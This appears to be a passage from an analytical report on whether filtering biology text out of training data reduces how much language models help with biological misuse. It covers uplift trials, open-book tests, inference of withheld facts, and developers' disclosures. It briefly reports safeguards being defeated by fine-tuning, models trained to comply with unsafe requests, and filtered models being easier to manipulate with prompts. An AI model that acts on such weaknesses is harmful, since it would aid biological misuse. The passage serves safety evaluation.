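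One explanation is that text can't convey tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a purely computational step, in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and the right way to join them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work.

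However, the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. People who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, so 41% may be too high for novices in general. But bad advice from the models evidently contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

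Other evidence suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier than it seems. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

These trials tested high-scoring models, while the claim about filtering concerns low-scoring ones. If high-scoring models add little in the laboratory because the difficulty lies in manual skill, then filtering removes little danger. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, facts matter more, and a model that lacks them would probably keep giving wrong advice. But the step that Rodriguez and colleagues examined mostly required analysing sequences that participants already had, not recalling facts. A filtered model could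 get better at such analysis through stronger general reasoning.

The direct test would be to give one group of novices a filtered model and another group an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues did this. The trial would have to be large if success were as rare as in the 2025 trial. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 10% to 5%. They would need fewer if they measured progress through intermediate steps.

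### Looking up the missing facts

A model's missing knowledge also matters less if someone can supply it. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, the filtered models did almost as well as the baseline on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract.

This test is easier than a real search because the researchers had already found a passage containing the answer. A person with a search tool has to find the passage, judge whether to trust it and often combine it with others. The test therefore does not show that a search tool would make a filtered model as useful as the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of their safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

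One objection to filtering as a whole is that many current models can search the web. To stop a model from looking up harmful facts, a developer needs the model to decline to use them or a monitor to catch the attempt. Filtering seems unnecessary if those safeguards work, and it does not help if they fail, because the model can then find the facts online.

The objection assumes that other safeguards either work completely or fail completely, and that the missing fact can always be found by searching. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of attempts to misuse a hosted model, and in 80% of the rest the user needs a fact that is hard to find by searching. A model that has the fact would help in 5% of all attempts, while a model filtered to remove it would help in 1%. Filtering should matter most for facts that appear in a huge training set but rarely in search results, such as a remark in an old forum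 thread.

O'Brien and colleagues reply instead that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. The trial by Zhang and colleagues counts against a broad version of this argument, since their unassisted novices had full internet access and still scored 5.1% on VCT. The AI models in the trial must have added something that search alone did not provide. However, those models had extensive knowledge of biology, so the result does not separate the benefit of stored facts from the benefit of having a model find and explain things.

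In one of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise, all participants received the scientific paper that described the underlying method. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as about the same. They suggest that, with the paper provided, participants had to interpret literature rather than find it. If the same held elsewhere, a model that could only read what users gave it would add little to what those users could do themselves. But this is a single exercise, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

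O'Brien and colleagues see a filtered model's ability to use supplied information as an advantage when the model is hosted. A company could filter its model, then connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. This would not work for open-weight models, because anyone running the model can connect it to a search tool or paste in a paper.

### Working out the missing facts

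A model may also infer a fact it has never read. Suppose a filter removes every mention of when a ferry reaches the mainland, but the remaining text includes its noon departure and its 40-minute crossing. A capable model can work out that the ferry arrives at 12:40. If the filter also removes the name of the captain's dog, the model can't work that out, because nothing else it knows implies the name. Filtering should therefore be more durable for arbitrary facts than for facts that follow from general knowledge.

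Some research, including work that Casper and colleagues cite, suggests that models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces. People also worked out every existing weapons technology without being able to read about it first. A model might in principle do the same, although some of those discoveries required experiments as well as thought. A filter's practical value depends on how much extra time, computation and laboratory work someone would need to make up for the missing text.

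The Deep Ignorance models could hardly have shown this ability, because they are small and their tests scored only fixed answers, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. If computation is proportional to the parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, Beam's pretraining took about 150 times as much as a Deep Ignorance model's. In the biology tests, Beam could also write up to 65,536 tokens before answering.

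gpt-oss-120b is the closest example of a large filtered model with published scores, and its filter especially targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet in Reflection's tests, all 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on questions from the expert's own field. The models had no tools, so they could not look up the answers.

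gpt-oss-120b may have scored as it did because it inferred answers from general biology, because the filter missed many documents, or because the filter targeted a narrower kind of text than the test covers. We can't distinguish these explanations without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The score does show that a model filtered for biosecurity is not necessarily weak on laboratory questions about dangerous pathogens.

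A cleaner test of inference would use facts that no model can have read. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support it. Because the results are unpublished, accurate predictions are hard to attribute to memory. Giving such a test to a filtered model and its baseline would show how much the missing text reduces the ability to infer new results, though 21 results are too few to measure a modest difference.

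Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of how a tool works, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) evaluates whether coding agents can re-create such tools from limited information. Withholding information from a publication or a training set protects little if a model can reconstruct it from what remains.

### Knowledge and tendencies

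A model's contribution to harm depends on its behavioral tendencies as well as its knowledge, and filtering seems to affect the two differently. Filtering biology text made the Deep Ignorance models hard to retrain on that subject. Two teams, including Maini and colleagues, filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text, but after safety training their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones.

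Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to tendencies, such as using abusive language or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text. Scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can leave a lasting gap.

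They present this as speculation, and their evidence is limited. The studies used different models, filters and attacks, so the type of content is only one possible reason for the different results. Some dangerous abilities also fit neither category well. Troubleshooting a failed experiment, for example, takes both facts and general reasoning skills that a model could learn from text about car repair or cooking. If the proposal is right, filtering should work less well for such skills than for isolated facts.

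Even so, the distinction helps explain what a filtered model is likely to do when someone asks for help with harm. It will often try to answer and get things wrong, because missing biology knowledge doesn't itself make a model refuse. The medical models did this when they took a question about colds to be about temperature. Zhang and colleagues think that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. The wrong advice in the 2025 laboratory trial suggests how this could work. However, about 83% of the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' own study tried to verify what the models told them, so they would probably catch some errors.

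### What developers disclose about filtering

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. The documents that OpenAI and Reflection published with their open-weight models omit similar details.

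| | gpt-oss-120b | Beam | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the filter | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content | Biology related to WMDP-Bio |
| Amount removed | Not given | Not given | 8–9% of documents with the strong filter |
| Comparison with an unfiltered model | None | None | Yes |
| Biology tests after adversarial training | Yes, with web browsing | None | Yes, without web browsing |

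OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Its further training was in some ways more demanding than that of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to browse the web, and gave it expert data on biological risk. An internal safety group concluded that the model still did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold. Outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

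That test addresses danger more directly than a proxy benchmark does, because it measures what a well-equipped attacker could get from the model. But it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The model might have stayed below the threshold because the filter worked, or because a model of its general ability would have done so without the filter.

Reflection describes its pretraining filter as a way to reduce safety risks, but the filter's listed targets do not include weapons knowledge. The company says it will add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. Beam's top score on the pathogen test is therefore unsurprising.

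Both companies base their case for release partly on missing knowledge and partly on comparisons with other open models. OpenAI argued that other open models nearly matched its adversarially trained one on most of the evaluations. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. Such comparisons may be fair for a single release, but they depend on what is already available. A series of models could greatly increase the help that anyone can download, even if each was only slightly more capable than the one before.
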